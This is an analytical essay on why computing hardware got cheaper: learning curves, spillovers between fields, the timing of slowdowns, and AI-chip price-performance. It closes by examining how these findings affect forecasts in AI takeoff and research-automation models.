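Chipmakers sometimes lower prices before their costs fall because they expect to learn from producing more. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, ran Texas Instruments' integrated-circuit business in the late 1960s and cut prices every quarter, even when the market did not require it, to gain sales and experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese foundries would charge about 9 per cent more if they ignored the value of future learning, and Japanese ones about 2 per cent more.

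### Why Wright's law and Moore's law look the same

Studies of Wright's law have trouble showing that volume causes costs to fall, because output usually grows exponentially. When output grows at rate g, cumulative production soon grows at g as well, so Z = Z₀ · e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = c₀ · Z₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

Cost therefore falls exponentially at rate wg, as it does under Moore's law with an improvement rate of k = wg. With w = 0.32 and output growing by 65 per cent a year (g = 0.5), k is 0.16. The same cost data fit both a law in which production causes improvement and one in which improvement depends only on time. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* makes the same point.

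Ups and downs in output could separate the effects of experience and time, but cumulative production smooths them out, so the logarithm of experience is nearly a straight line in time. Irwin and Klenow ran into this problem when they allowed costs to fall with time as well as with experience. The learning rate dropped from 18.4 to 1.3 per cent for 1-megabit chips and rose from 18.7 to 31.5 per cent for 4-megabit chips. The 4-megabit estimates also implied that, without added experience, costs would have risen by about 17 per cent a quarter, which is hard to believe. The results still have some value, because the estimates for three earlier generations hardly moved and the average learning rate fell only from 20 to 18 per cent. But they are least stable for the newest chips, for which there were fewer data.

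Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that the error generally makes learning look larger than it is. When a product gets cheaper for any reason, people buy more of it, so some of the extra output is a result of the falling cost. Suppose cost falls at rate a for reasons unrelated to output, and demand grows at rate d even at a constant price. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If price equals cost, then

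k = a + w·g

g = d + ε·k

A researcher who credits the whole fall to experience reports an exponent of k/g. By the first equation, k/g equals w + a/g, which is too high whenever a is above zero.

DRAM shows how large the error could be. Its cost fell at a long-run rate of 0.45 a year, and Irwin and Klenow assumed a demand elasticity of 1.8. If d is 0.10, an invented value, output grows at a rate of 0.91 a year. Each row of the table describes a scenario that would produce exactly these figures.

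| True learning rate | Yearly cost fall from learning (w·g) | Yearly cost fall from other causes (a) | Learning rate that a simple fit would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.45 | 29% |
| 7% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 29% |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.16 | 29% |
| 29% | 0.45 | 0 | 29% |

An industry that learned nothing from production would therefore appear to have a learning rate of 29 per cent, close to the 28 per cent that chipmakers used to quote. Nordhaus also found that learning estimates depend on the form of the equation, and warned that inflated estimates lead planners to favour technologies that only seem to have high learning rates.

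### Improvement before production, and production for war

Wright's law predicts very little improvement in a technology before anyone sells it, because producers have almost no experience making it. But Funk and Magee (2015) found that the technologies they studied at this stage had improved a great deal. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) discuss this finding in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* and conclude that production experience was probably not the main cause of improvement, at least in this period. Research in companies and laboratories is the obvious alternative explanation. EUV lithography, for example, went through years of development in US national laboratories before any factory used it.

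Despite this finding, volume may still matter later on. Laboratories mostly improve what a device can do, and they can count a process as a success even if its yield is only 2 per cent. Factories mostly make the device cheaper and more reliable.

To separate the effect of learning from that of time, Lafond and colleagues studied US military production in the Second World War, when output rose because of the needs of the war rather than falling costs, and factories often ran at full capacity. Output also rose and fell sharply, so experience did not build up at a steady rate. Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production steeply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even while output was dropping.

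One study used monthly labour data for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late costs for 523 military products, and ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches. On average, about half of the fall in cost came from growing experience and the rest from a trend that continued regardless of experience. This is good evidence that higher output can lower costs, but the size of the effect varied widely between products.

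Applying the wartime estimate of one half to chips would be a mistake. The share due to experience, w·g/(a + w·g) in the notation above, rises with the growth rate of output, and wartime output grew extremely fast. "Experience" in these data may also include new machinery and research that grew along with production. One study that Lafond and colleagues cite found that more capital accounted for most of the gains in labour productivity at shipyards building Liberty cargo ships. Military suppliers also had unusual incentives, because they kept little of what they saved when the government renegotiated prices according to their actual costs.

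### How much of the progress volume explains

The best estimates of the learning rate for both memory chips and foundries are near 20 per cent. At that rate, the growth of output limits how much of the 0.45 yearly fall in DRAM cost can come from volume. If output grew by 10 per cent a year, learning would contribute 0.03, or about 7 per cent of the total. At 50 per cent a year, it would contribute 0.13, or 29 per cent. Even if output doubled every year, which would multiply it a million times in twenty years, learning would explain only half.

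Output grows much faster when measured in bits or transistors instead of chips, but this measure counts miniaturisation as production experience. A factory that puts four times as many bits on each chip produces four times as many bits from the same number of wafers.

These figures also assume that experience accumulates over decades, but Irwin and Klenow found that most of it did not carry over from one chip generation to the next. In their data, DRAM capacity rose from 4 kilobits per chip in 1974 to 16 megabits in 1991, or about 0.49 a year in logs. If a chip of each generation cost as much as its predecessor had at the same age, the larger capacity alone would lower the cost per bit by 0.49 a year, slightly faster than the observed 0.45. Learning would then explain why each generation got cheaper during its life, but none of the long-run trend.

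Learning also matters for the trend because each new generation of chips has to become cheaper per bit than a mature one. If wafers cost the same and hold as many chips, a new chip with four times the bits but a yield of 10 per cent costs more than twice as much per bit as an old one with a yield of 90 per cent. The new chip becomes cheaper only when its yield passes about 23 per cent, and chipmakers raise the yield by producing. Without buyers for the first expensive chips, chipmakers would have found it much harder to turn miniaturisation into lower prices.

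The weak link between generations may also be specific to memory. The foundry estimates suggest that experience with one technology helps with others, and TSMC told investors it expected its 7-nanometre process to benefit from what it had learned at 10 nanometres. If so, some learning carries over from one generation to the next, and producing in volume directly contributes to the long-run fall in the cost of chips. I would guess that this learning accounts for less than a third of that fall, but most of the fall within a single generation.

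## What the long series of computer prices and performance show about timing

Mass markets, knowledge from other fields, miniaturisation and production experience could all make chips improve fast, and all were present in most decades. But each would change the pace at different times, so these explanations can be tested against long records of computer prices and performance.

In Basnet and Magee's model, every field draws on one steadily growing pool of ideas, so a technology should improve at a constant rate as long as its physics stays the same. If mass markets drive improvement, it should speed up after a large new group of buyers arrives, perhaps a few years later. If users are leaving for specialised chips, as Thompson and Spanuth argue, improvement should slow in general-purpose processors but not in specialised chips. If miniaturisation is reaching its physical limits, improvement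 should slow in every kind of chip, regardless of demand.

### Before and after 1944

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected the speed and cost of 253 computing devices, up to the personal computers of 2006. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in 80 seconds. The cost includes the machine's price, spread over its working life, and the cost of running it.

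Until the 1940s, computing improved by about 3 per cent a year, probably about as fast as the rest of the economy. The best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five rounds.

Nordhaus estimates that the trend in the cost of computation broke in 1944, although the data are also consistent with nearby years. The cost then fell by about 31 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980 and about 47 per cent a year after 1980 (logarithmic rates of 0.37 and 0.64).

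Shrinking chips can't have started the fast improvement in computing, which began in the 1940s, because the transistor dates from 1947 and the first integrated circuits from around 1959. In that decade engineers began to build computers from vacuum tubes, which were already used in radios, and armies wanted machines to calculate the paths of shells and design atomic weapons. The radio technology and the military demand arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell from when the improvement began which mattered more.

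Most explanations do not easily account for the 1970s. Progress slowed to 0.22 a year, and by one of Nordhaus's two methods the slowdown had already begun in the 1960s. Yet the market for integrated circuits had grown enormously during the 1960s, and chipmakers were shrinking components quickly. Nordhaus could not find the cause. Some of the slowdown may come from the measurements, since Nordhaus changed performance measures around 1975. To check the whole chain of measures, Nordhaus timed simple arithmetic on a modern computer, which was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index. This check confirms the total improvement but cannot show when it happened.

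Progress sped up again from about 1985, a few years after IBM launched its personal computer. We would expect this if new mass markets drive improvement.

### How steady technologies can produce an accelerating record

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether six series had improved at a constant exponential rate. The series cover data storage, data transmission and computation, each with and without adjustment for cost, and five begin in the nineteenth century. They include only record values, meaning those better than all earlier ones.

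The researchers fitted a curve whose doubling time can change:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and speed of the curve. As λ approaches 0, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Its growth rate at time t is β / (1 + λ(α + βt)), and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by that rate, so the doubling time changes by 0.693 × λ years every year. If λ were −0.1, the doubling time would shrink by about 25 days a year, so one that started at two years would reach zero after 29 years. Performance would then be infinite, so growth of this kind has to break down before then.

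In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant exponential. Two exponentials joined at a single break fitted about as well as the smoothly accelerating curve, so the data don't show whether progress sped up gradually or all at once. The estimated dates when the accelerating curve would reach infinite performance were too uncertain to be useful.

A long series can accelerate even if each technology in it improves at a steady rate, so acceleration does not by itself rule out a steady pool of ideas. The computation series, for example, runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. If an old technology improves at 0.03 a year and a new one starts out a thousand times worse but improves at 0.35, the new one overtakes the old after about 22 years. From then on, the best available performance improves more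 than ten times as fast, although neither technology's rate has changed.

If several technologies each improve at a constant exponential rate, improvement in the best available one can speed up over time but never slow down. A slowdown is therefore better evidence than an acceleration that the individual rates were not constant. Nagy and colleagues could not have detected the most recent slowdown, because their data came from a compilation published in 2006.

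### The speed-up of the 1990s

Microprocessor performance grew faster in the 1990s than in the decades before or the years just after. Pillai (2013), in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, measured how fast Intel's and AMD's processors ran standard programs and found that performance grew by 28.4 per cent a year in 1971–89, 50.2 per cent in 1990–2000 and 22.9 per cent in 2001–08. Pillai used performance rather than prices because changes in demand or competition can move prices without any change in technology.

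In Pillai's model, the long-run pace of improvement depends on how quickly equipment makers such as ASML and Nikon bring out machines for making smaller transistors, and on how well processor designers turn the extra transistors into speed. Pillai estimates that the acceleration of the 1990s came from the equipment makers and the later slowdown from the designers.

Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, calculates how the pace of new equipment generations affected the cost of transistors. Each new generation halved the silicon area that a transistor needed, while the cost of processing a given area stayed nearly constant for decades. A new generation every three years therefore lowers the cost of a transistor by 21 per cent a year, and one every two years lowers it by 29 per cent. The industry moved from three years to two in the mid-1990s.

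Flamm gives two reasons for the change. One is the technology roadmap that SEMATECH sponsored in the early 1990s to speed up new generations and help US chipmakers compete. The other applies only to Intel, which stopped making DRAM in 1985 and by 1991 was three years behind the memory makers in adopting new generations. Intel moved to a two-year cycle before the rest of the industry and caught up in 1997. Some of the acceleration that Pillai measured was therefore a one-time effect of Intel catching up.

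The roadmap's sponsors, worried about foreign competitors, seem to have sped up the whole industry by coordinating suppliers who already had much of the knowledge. This was a spillover between firms more than between fields. The personal computer boom of the same years could also have paid for the faster pace.

### Heat and the slowdown after 2000

Until about 2004, smaller transistors were faster and used less power. Making a transistor 30 per cent shorter allowed a clock rate (the number of steps a chip performs per second) about 40 per cent higher and halved the power it used. Then the power needed at higher clock rates made chips too hot for ordinary cooling, so clock rates stopped rising.

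Designers instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip. This helps only with work that programmers can divide among the cores. If a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

Flamm found that the integer performance of Intel's desktop processors on single programs rose by 58 per cent a year in 1995–2000, about 33 per cent in 2000–04 and 17 per cent in 2005–16. Measured in logarithms, the rate fell by about two thirds between the first period and the last. Without faster switching, the exponent in Basnet and Magee's scaling formula falls from 3 to 2, which would cut the rate by only a third. Much of the remaining slowdown probably occurred because, as Pillai identified, designers could no longer make such good use of extra transistors.

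Departing users can't have started this slowdown, because personal computers were still selling well and Nvidia released CUDA only in 2007. Users who left later may have prolonged the slowdown.

### Did Intel's prices keep falling?

Prices are harder to compare over time, because a processor from 2010 is a different product from one made in 2000. Flamm used hedonic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature, such as the clock rate or the number of cores, adds to a chip's price. Flamm then used these estimates to calculate how much the price changed for a chip with the same features. The table gives the results for the list prices of Intel's desktop processors.

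| Period | Change in quality-adjusted price per year |
|---|---|
| September 1998 – December 2001 | −71.5% |
| December 2001 – April 2004 | −49.6% |
| April 2004 – January 2006 | −9.6% |
| January 2006 – January 2009 | −35.4% |
| January 2009 – November 2010 | −13.3% |
| November 2010 – July 2014 | −3.5% |

Competition explains some of the changes in the pace of improvement. Intel seemed to be falling behind AMD in the early 2000s, and prices fell faster again after Intel responded with a new design in 2006.

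An earlier study found that Intel's quality-adjusted prices kept falling as fast as ever. Flamm argues that this was most likely a statistical artefact, because the regression left out features that affect what a chip costs to make. To show how the error arises, Flamm simulated prices for twelve invented processor models over two periods, with the price of any given set of features falling by $10. A regression that included the right features correctly estimated the $10 fall, but one that included only speed gave an estimate of about $75.

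The error came from a feature that added little speed but a lot to the price, which raised the regression's estimate of the value of a unit of speed to $4.13. Later models had clock rates 500 units higher, and in the simulation each of those units was worth only $4. The regression therefore predicted that the later models would cost $2,065 more. They cost $1,990 more, and the $75 difference appeared in the results as a fall in price.

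The simulation shows that leaving out features can hide a slowdown, but it doesn't show that this happened in the earlier study. With other invented numbers, the error could go the other way. Flamm's case is stronger because other prices also stopped falling as fast. Export prices of Korean DRAM fell by about 38 per cent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2 per cent a year until 2016. Foundries' quality-adjusted wafer prices fell by 16 per cent in 2005 but only 8 per cent in 2010. Weaker competition may have contributed to the slowdown, since by 2011 three firms made 80 to 90 per cent of DRAM sales.

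Intel maintained that its cost per transistor was still falling quickly, while many firms that buy from foundries complained that theirs had stopped falling. Flamm attributes the difference to production volume. A set of lithography masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 but $10 million to $18 million for 14-nanometre chips. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the cost rose from around $100 a wafer to between $2,000 and $3,600. Intel made perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, so it could spread the cost over far more wafers. Wide use therefore affects which buyers still gain from a new generation of chips.

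Even Intel's cost reductions slowed. It had forecast that transistors in its 10-nanometre generation would cost 41 per cent less than those in the previous one. Because that generation arrived in 2019 instead of 2017, the cost per transistor fell by under 10 per cent a year instead of 21 per cent.

### Counting graphics processors and cloud services

The slowdown looks smaller when newer kinds of hardware are included. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and combined the costs of general processors and graphics processors. Nobody knows how much of the world's computing runs on each, so they tried three assumptions. In two, graphics processors' share of computing rises from 1 per cent in 2006 to either 5 or 50 per cent, and in the third it matches their share in the 500 fastest supercomputers.

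Their tables give base-10 logarithms as percentages, so a figure of 19.5 means that the price of computing fell by 36 per cent a year. The table below shows the converted figures.

| Computing cost, yearly fall | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General processors | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| Graphics processors | – | 28% (from 2006) | 17% |
| Both, slow adoption of graphics processors | 36% | 19% | 4% |
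| Both, supercomputer shares | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| Both, fast adoption of graphics processors | 36% | 19% | 17% |

In Coyle and Hampton's figures, the annual fall in computing costs roughly halves after 2005 under all three assumptions, although they conclude that it slowed only from the mid-2010s. Their measures of how much work a processor can do at once fit the later date, since they keep improving at about the old rate until around 2015. With fast adoption of graphics processors, the fall in costs hardly slows after 2015, so in that case the main slowdown dates from 2005.

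Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet, shows a similar pattern. Adjusted for performance, Amazon's prices for two popular services in the UK fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s. Competition between providers could have caused much of that fall without any change in the chips.

### AI chips and shorter numbers

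AI chips seem to be an exception to the slowdown, but some of their gains come from less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to formats that use fewer bits per number, which need less storage and computing. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations a chip can do per second, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, so a chip can appear twice as fast just because each operation is smaller.

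"Huang's law", the claim that Nvidia's chips double in performance about every year, is based on comparing older chips on 16-bit numbers with newer ones on numbers as short as 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that this makes progress look nearly twice as fast as it is. Gains from using shorter numbers can't continue for long, because a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove.

At a fixed precision, progress is slower but still fast. Across all of Nvidia's data-centre processors from 2007 to 2025, speed per dollar rose by 40.8 per cent a year on 16-bit numbers and 31.3 per cent on 32-bit numbers, without adjusting for inflation. The 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, so it includes a one-time gain from the switch to shorter numbers. Over eighteen years, the gap between the two rates compounds to a factor of about 3.5.

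Specialisation gave another one-time gain. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in a single step. Together with the 16-bit circuits, they raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Power use also rose, from 171 watts for the best chip of 2007 to 1,100 watts for the best chip of 2025. Memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data) per dollar improved by only 5 to 8 per cent a year, so many programs gain less than the headline figures.

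Epoch AI estimates that price-performance rose by 49 per cent a year in 2023–25, after inflation. This estimate already allows for precision, because it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each. A chip gets the same score for 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second as for 200 trillion 8-bit ones. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

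The price also depends on who is paying. Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, but Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of the GB300 includes Nvidia's profit. A change in Nvidia's margin would change price-performance even if the chips stayed the same.

### How the measure changes the verdict

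In Coyle and Hampton's data for general processors from 2015 to 2022, computing became about 11 per cent cheaper a year for running many whole-number tasks at once, but about 15 per cent more expensive for running a single task with decimal numbers. Someone running a web server would have seen continued progress, while a scientist whose program can't be divided would have seen prices rise.

Even tests meant to measure the same thing give different results. Nordhaus compared two sets of tests on the same 30 personal computers released over about a year. One gave an improvement of 38 per cent a year and the other 24 per cent, and the organisations behind the tests could not explain the difference.

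Prices and performance can also move differently. DRAM prices fell by 43 per cent a year from 1980 to 1985, but by only 25 per cent a year over the next five years and 17 per cent a year over the five after that. Flamm attributes much of this slowdown to trade disputes between Western governments and Asian memory makers. According to Nordhaus, computing as a whole sped up in these years.

People disagree about when progress slowed partly because they want different things from a computer. Clock rates stopped rising around 2004, and the speed of a single task has improved more slowly since. Growth in the amount of work a general-purpose processor can do at once slowed around 2015. AI chips show no clear slowdown in performance per dollar, but their memory bandwidth per dollar has improved slowly throughout.

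### Which predictions fit the dates

Physical limits are the explanation that best fits the slowdown. Improvement in memory chips, foundry wafers and Intel's processors all slowed between about 2004 and 2016, even though smartphones were creating an enormous new market for chips. But graphics processors kept improving because their work is easy to divide, which let designers keep using extra transistors after clock rates stopped rising. Flamm expected computing costs to fall much more slowly from 2020 on, but AI chips have since improved faster than that.

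The steady pool of ideas in Basnet and Magee's model can't explain the slowdown by itself. The model can account for it only through the physics, with the exponent for chips falling once shrinking transistors no longer made them faster.

After 2015, general processors got 3 per cent cheaper a year and graphics processors 17 per cent. Users leaving general processors may explain part of this gap, but heat limits would also produce a gap if they hurt general processors more. The price decline for graphics processors also slowed, from 28 to 17 per cent a year, even though they were gaining users.

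The evidence on mass markets is mixed. Progress sped up in the 1980s as personal computers spread, but not in the 1960s, when chip sales were growing much faster. AI is the largest recent test. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $27 billion in mid-2024, while performance per dollar barely improved. Between then and the end of 2025, the Blackwell chips arrived and quarterly spending reached $60 billion.

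Over a longer period, there is still no sign that AI spending has sped up progress. After correcting for precision, the GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is an improvement of about 49 per cent a year, the same rate as in 2023–25. The comparison rests on two chips. New designs also take years to develop, so the extra revenue may not have had its full effect yet.

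That delay is also a weakness of the test. If a new market can affect chips two, five or ten years later, some earlier market could explain almost any acceleration. The roadmap of the 1990s comes closest to an experiment, since its sponsors tried to speed up new generations of chips for reasons other than new demand. But sales of personal computers were growing at the same time, and Intel was catching up with the memory makers, so even here the dates don't show how much each contributed.

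## What spillovers mean for forecasts of computing hardware

Forecasts of AI usually need a forecast of hardware, because the amount of computing that a dollar buys limits how large an AI system companies can train and how many copies they can run. Forecasters can extend the past trend in price-performance, or they can estimate how much research produced that trend and how much progress more research would bring. The second method depends heavily on the source of the past improvement. A surge in chipmakers' own research should bring much faster progress if that research produced nearly all of the improvement, but less if other fields supplied a large part.

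### Eighteen times the effort for the same pace

Most estimates start from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They treated Moore's law as steady growth in transistors per chip at a logarithmic rate of 0.35 a year. They measured research input by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with a degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

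The number of researchers rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, and its natural logarithm rose by about 0.067 a year. The transistor count kept growing at a steady rate, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

Chips still respond to research unusually well. In Bloom and colleagues' model, ideas get harder to find as a technology improves, and a parameter β measures how quickly this happens. With steady growth, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips it is 0.07/0.35 = 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and 7.2 for maize seed. Research effort on maize seed rose 23-fold in forty years, while yields grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year.

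Bloom and colleagues suggest that because chips are general-purpose, demand for better ones is growing so fast that firms find it worth paying for ever more research to keep up the pace of improvement. In their account, wide use explains why the research effort grew, and a low β explains why it achieved so much. But β may be low partly because other fields supplied ideas that chipmakers did not pay for.

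Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes what the 18-fold rise means, objecting to the use of doublings as the benchmark. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first one did, and it is hardly surprising that this takes more people. The objection weakens the claim that research has become less productive, but it does not affect hardware forecasts, which need only the two growth rates.

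Objections to how Bloom and colleagues count effort affect forecasts. The blog Nintil describes their method as taking progress as given and calculating what it cost. But much of the spending has little to do with transistor density. The share of Intel's patents that concerned semiconductors fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several ways of weighting each firm's spending by its patents, and the rise in effort ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold. Dividing 0.35 by the corresponding growth rates gives 7.3 and 4.6 per cent more transistors, respectively, for each 1 per cent of extra effort. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

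Dividing by graduates' income is also imperfect. If more people now go to university, the average graduate may be less talented than in 1971, and the calculation would then overstate the rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with national income per person and got similar results.

### From history to a return on research

Models of AI "takeoff" are meant to predict how quickly AI will go from doing some of people's thinking work to doing all of it. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) describes the best-known one. Epoch AI programmed this model and put it online (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

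Davidson summarizes the history of chips with the return r, the number of times the computing that a dollar buys doubles each time cumulative research spending doubles. Cumulative spending matters because today's chips build on all earlier research. To estimate r, Davidson took spending data from Bloom and colleagues, adjusted them for inflation instead of wages, and divided the growth in price-performance by the growth in cumulative spending. The rates in the table are logarithmic.

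| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of price-performance | Return r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 0.079 | 0.53 | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 0.085 | 0.61 | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 0.054 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors | 0.054 | 0.28 | 5.2 |

Davidson sets the current return on research at 5.2 and assumes it falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits. Even at 5.2, ideas get harder to find, because each doubling of price-performance takes 14 per cent more research than the one before.

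Davidson then supposes that investors recognise how valuable AI is and that chip research starts to grow by 17 per cent a year, compared with about 4 per cent in 2000–2020. The 17 per cent is a guess based on cases such as the growth of US defence research after 1950 (15 per cent a year) and of Nvidia's research budget in 2016–2021 (19 per cent). Price-performance would eventually improve at 5.2 × 0.17 = 0.88 a year, doubling about every nine months.

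When yearly spending starts to grow faster, the growth rate of cumulative spending could take more than ten years to catch up, because the old spending makes up most of the total at first. If yearly spending had long grown at 0.04 per year and suddenly began to grow at 0.17, cumulative spending would be growing at about 0.07 after five years and 0.11 after ten.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research group Forethought, applies the same number, r, to AI that does the research itself. It describes a loop in which AI takes over the thinking work at chip designers, foundries and equipment makers. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who then design still better chips. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of research then more than doubles the number of AI researchers available for the next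 round.

They begin with a return of about 5, then lower it to 3 because they assume that thinking work is 60 per cent of the input to chip research. They double this to 6 because more computing also makes each AI more capable, then reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They estimate a roughly 65 per cent chance that this loop alone would speed up AI progress, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

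Davidson's returns come from a period when research grew slowly. If AI suddenly multiplied the number of researchers, many might repeat one another's work or wait for the same results. Bloom and colleagues expect such losses to be greater when effort doubles within a year than when it rises gradually, so the historical return could overstate the return from a sudden surge. The title of Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* refers to this problem.

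### The research that nobody counted

Bloom and colleagues set spillovers aside because, they argue, progress in materials science that led to better chips would raise the measured productivity of chip research, whereas they found that productivity fell. This is a good reason to ignore spillovers when asking whether ideas are getting harder to find, but not when estimating how much improvement an extra unit of chip research causes, which takeoff models require. If other fields supplied half of the improvement in every year, measured productivity would still have fallen 18-fold, but the return on chipmakers' own research would be half of what it appears to be.

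The estimated return to research effort depends on how much of the improvement came from other fields. The number of transistors on a processor grows at about 0.36 a year and research effort at 0.067, which gives a return of 0.36/0.067 = 5.4. If half of the improvement, 0.18 a year, came from other fields, the return would be 0.18/0.067 = 2.7. The one-half share is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true share.

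Both versions fit the past equally well, but they give different forecasts once effort changes. The table's second column attributes all improvement to chipmakers, while the third assumes that other fields keep contributing 0.18 a year whatever chipmakers do.

| Growth of chip research effort | Improvement rate if chipmakers did everything | Improvement rate if other fields add a steady 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
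| 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.067 (the historical rate) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Leaving out spillovers makes the forecast too high when effort speeds up and too low when it slows down. At effort growth of 0.17, the gap between 0.91 and 0.64 becomes a 16-fold difference in price-performance after ten years. The gap would open slowly, because cumulative research responds slowly to changes in effort.

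Changes in spillovers over time would also distort the measured history of research productivity. If other fields supplied three quarters of the improvement in 1971 and one quarter in 2014, chipmakers' own contribution tripled, and the productivity of their research fell 6-fold instead of 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues mention this possibility but know of no evidence that spillovers shrank. Pichler and colleagues found that links between fields have grown stronger, which suggests the opposite.

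The Forethought estimate survives a large correction. The table repeats its steps with the starting return cut in half.

| Step | Published estimate | If other fields supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| Return on all chip research | 5 | 2.5 |
| Thinking work only | 3 | 1.5 |
| More capable AI from more computing | 6 | 3 |
| Easiest improvements already made | 4 | 2 |

A return of 2 is above 1, so the loop would still speed up. Other fields would have to account for three quarters of past improvement to bring the return down to 1. The result depends more on the third step, the doubling for more capable AI. Without it, the published estimate would be 2 and the corrected one would be 1, at which progress would be exponential with a constant growth rate.

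### If AI speeds up chip research alone

AI already helps engineers lay out chips, and companies can automate this work sooner than research on new light sources or materials, which needs physical experiments. If the supporting fields keep advancing at their old pace, the third column of the table of improvement rates is the better guide.

The effect could be stronger than that column suggests, because chip research may depend on new outside knowledge as well as add to it. In the network model of Pichler and colleagues, suppose that chipmakers make half of their citations to a supporting field that uses only its own knowledge. Research effort and knowledge both grow by 5 per cent a year in each field. AI then triples the growth rate of research effort in chips alone. With the parameters of their two-technology example, growth in chip knowledge rises from 5 to 11.7 per cent. If β, the influence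 of existing knowledge, is 0.9, which is close to their estimates from patents, growth rises only to 6.8 per cent. This second case sets α, the effect of research effort, at 0.1 so that growth also starts at 5 per cent. Tripling the growth rate of effort in both fields would raise growth in chip knowledge to 15 per cent in either case.

Slow supporting fields also lengthen each round of improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that takeoff models neglect it. In the usual equation, a strong enough feedback loop drives growth to infinity within a finite time. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each round takes a fixed time, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each round.

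Chips have a long generation time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that factories can start printing a new design within weeks but would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Designs that need a new process or machine take much longer, as extreme-ultraviolet lithography did. AI that speeds up only circuit design would leave most of that delay in place.

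### If AI speeds up every field

AI that can do chip research can probably also do much of the research in chemistry, optics and materials science. If it raises growth in all of these fields by the same proportion, the outside contribution rises along with the chipmakers' own. In the illustrative case, growth of 0.17 instead of 0.067 multiplies the outside contribution of 0.18 by about 2.5, to 0.46, and the total is again 0.91. A forecast that credits chipmakers with all of the improvement is then correct, because growth in the fields it leaves out has risen by the same proportion as growth in chipmaking.

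In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors that make one another more productive. In the model, advances in one sector speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these two feedback effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

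The 5 per cent shows how much the links between sectors can add. The forecast is therefore sensitive to the strength of those links. That strength is much less certain than the growth rates of chips or research budgets, because economists have mostly estimated it from patents.

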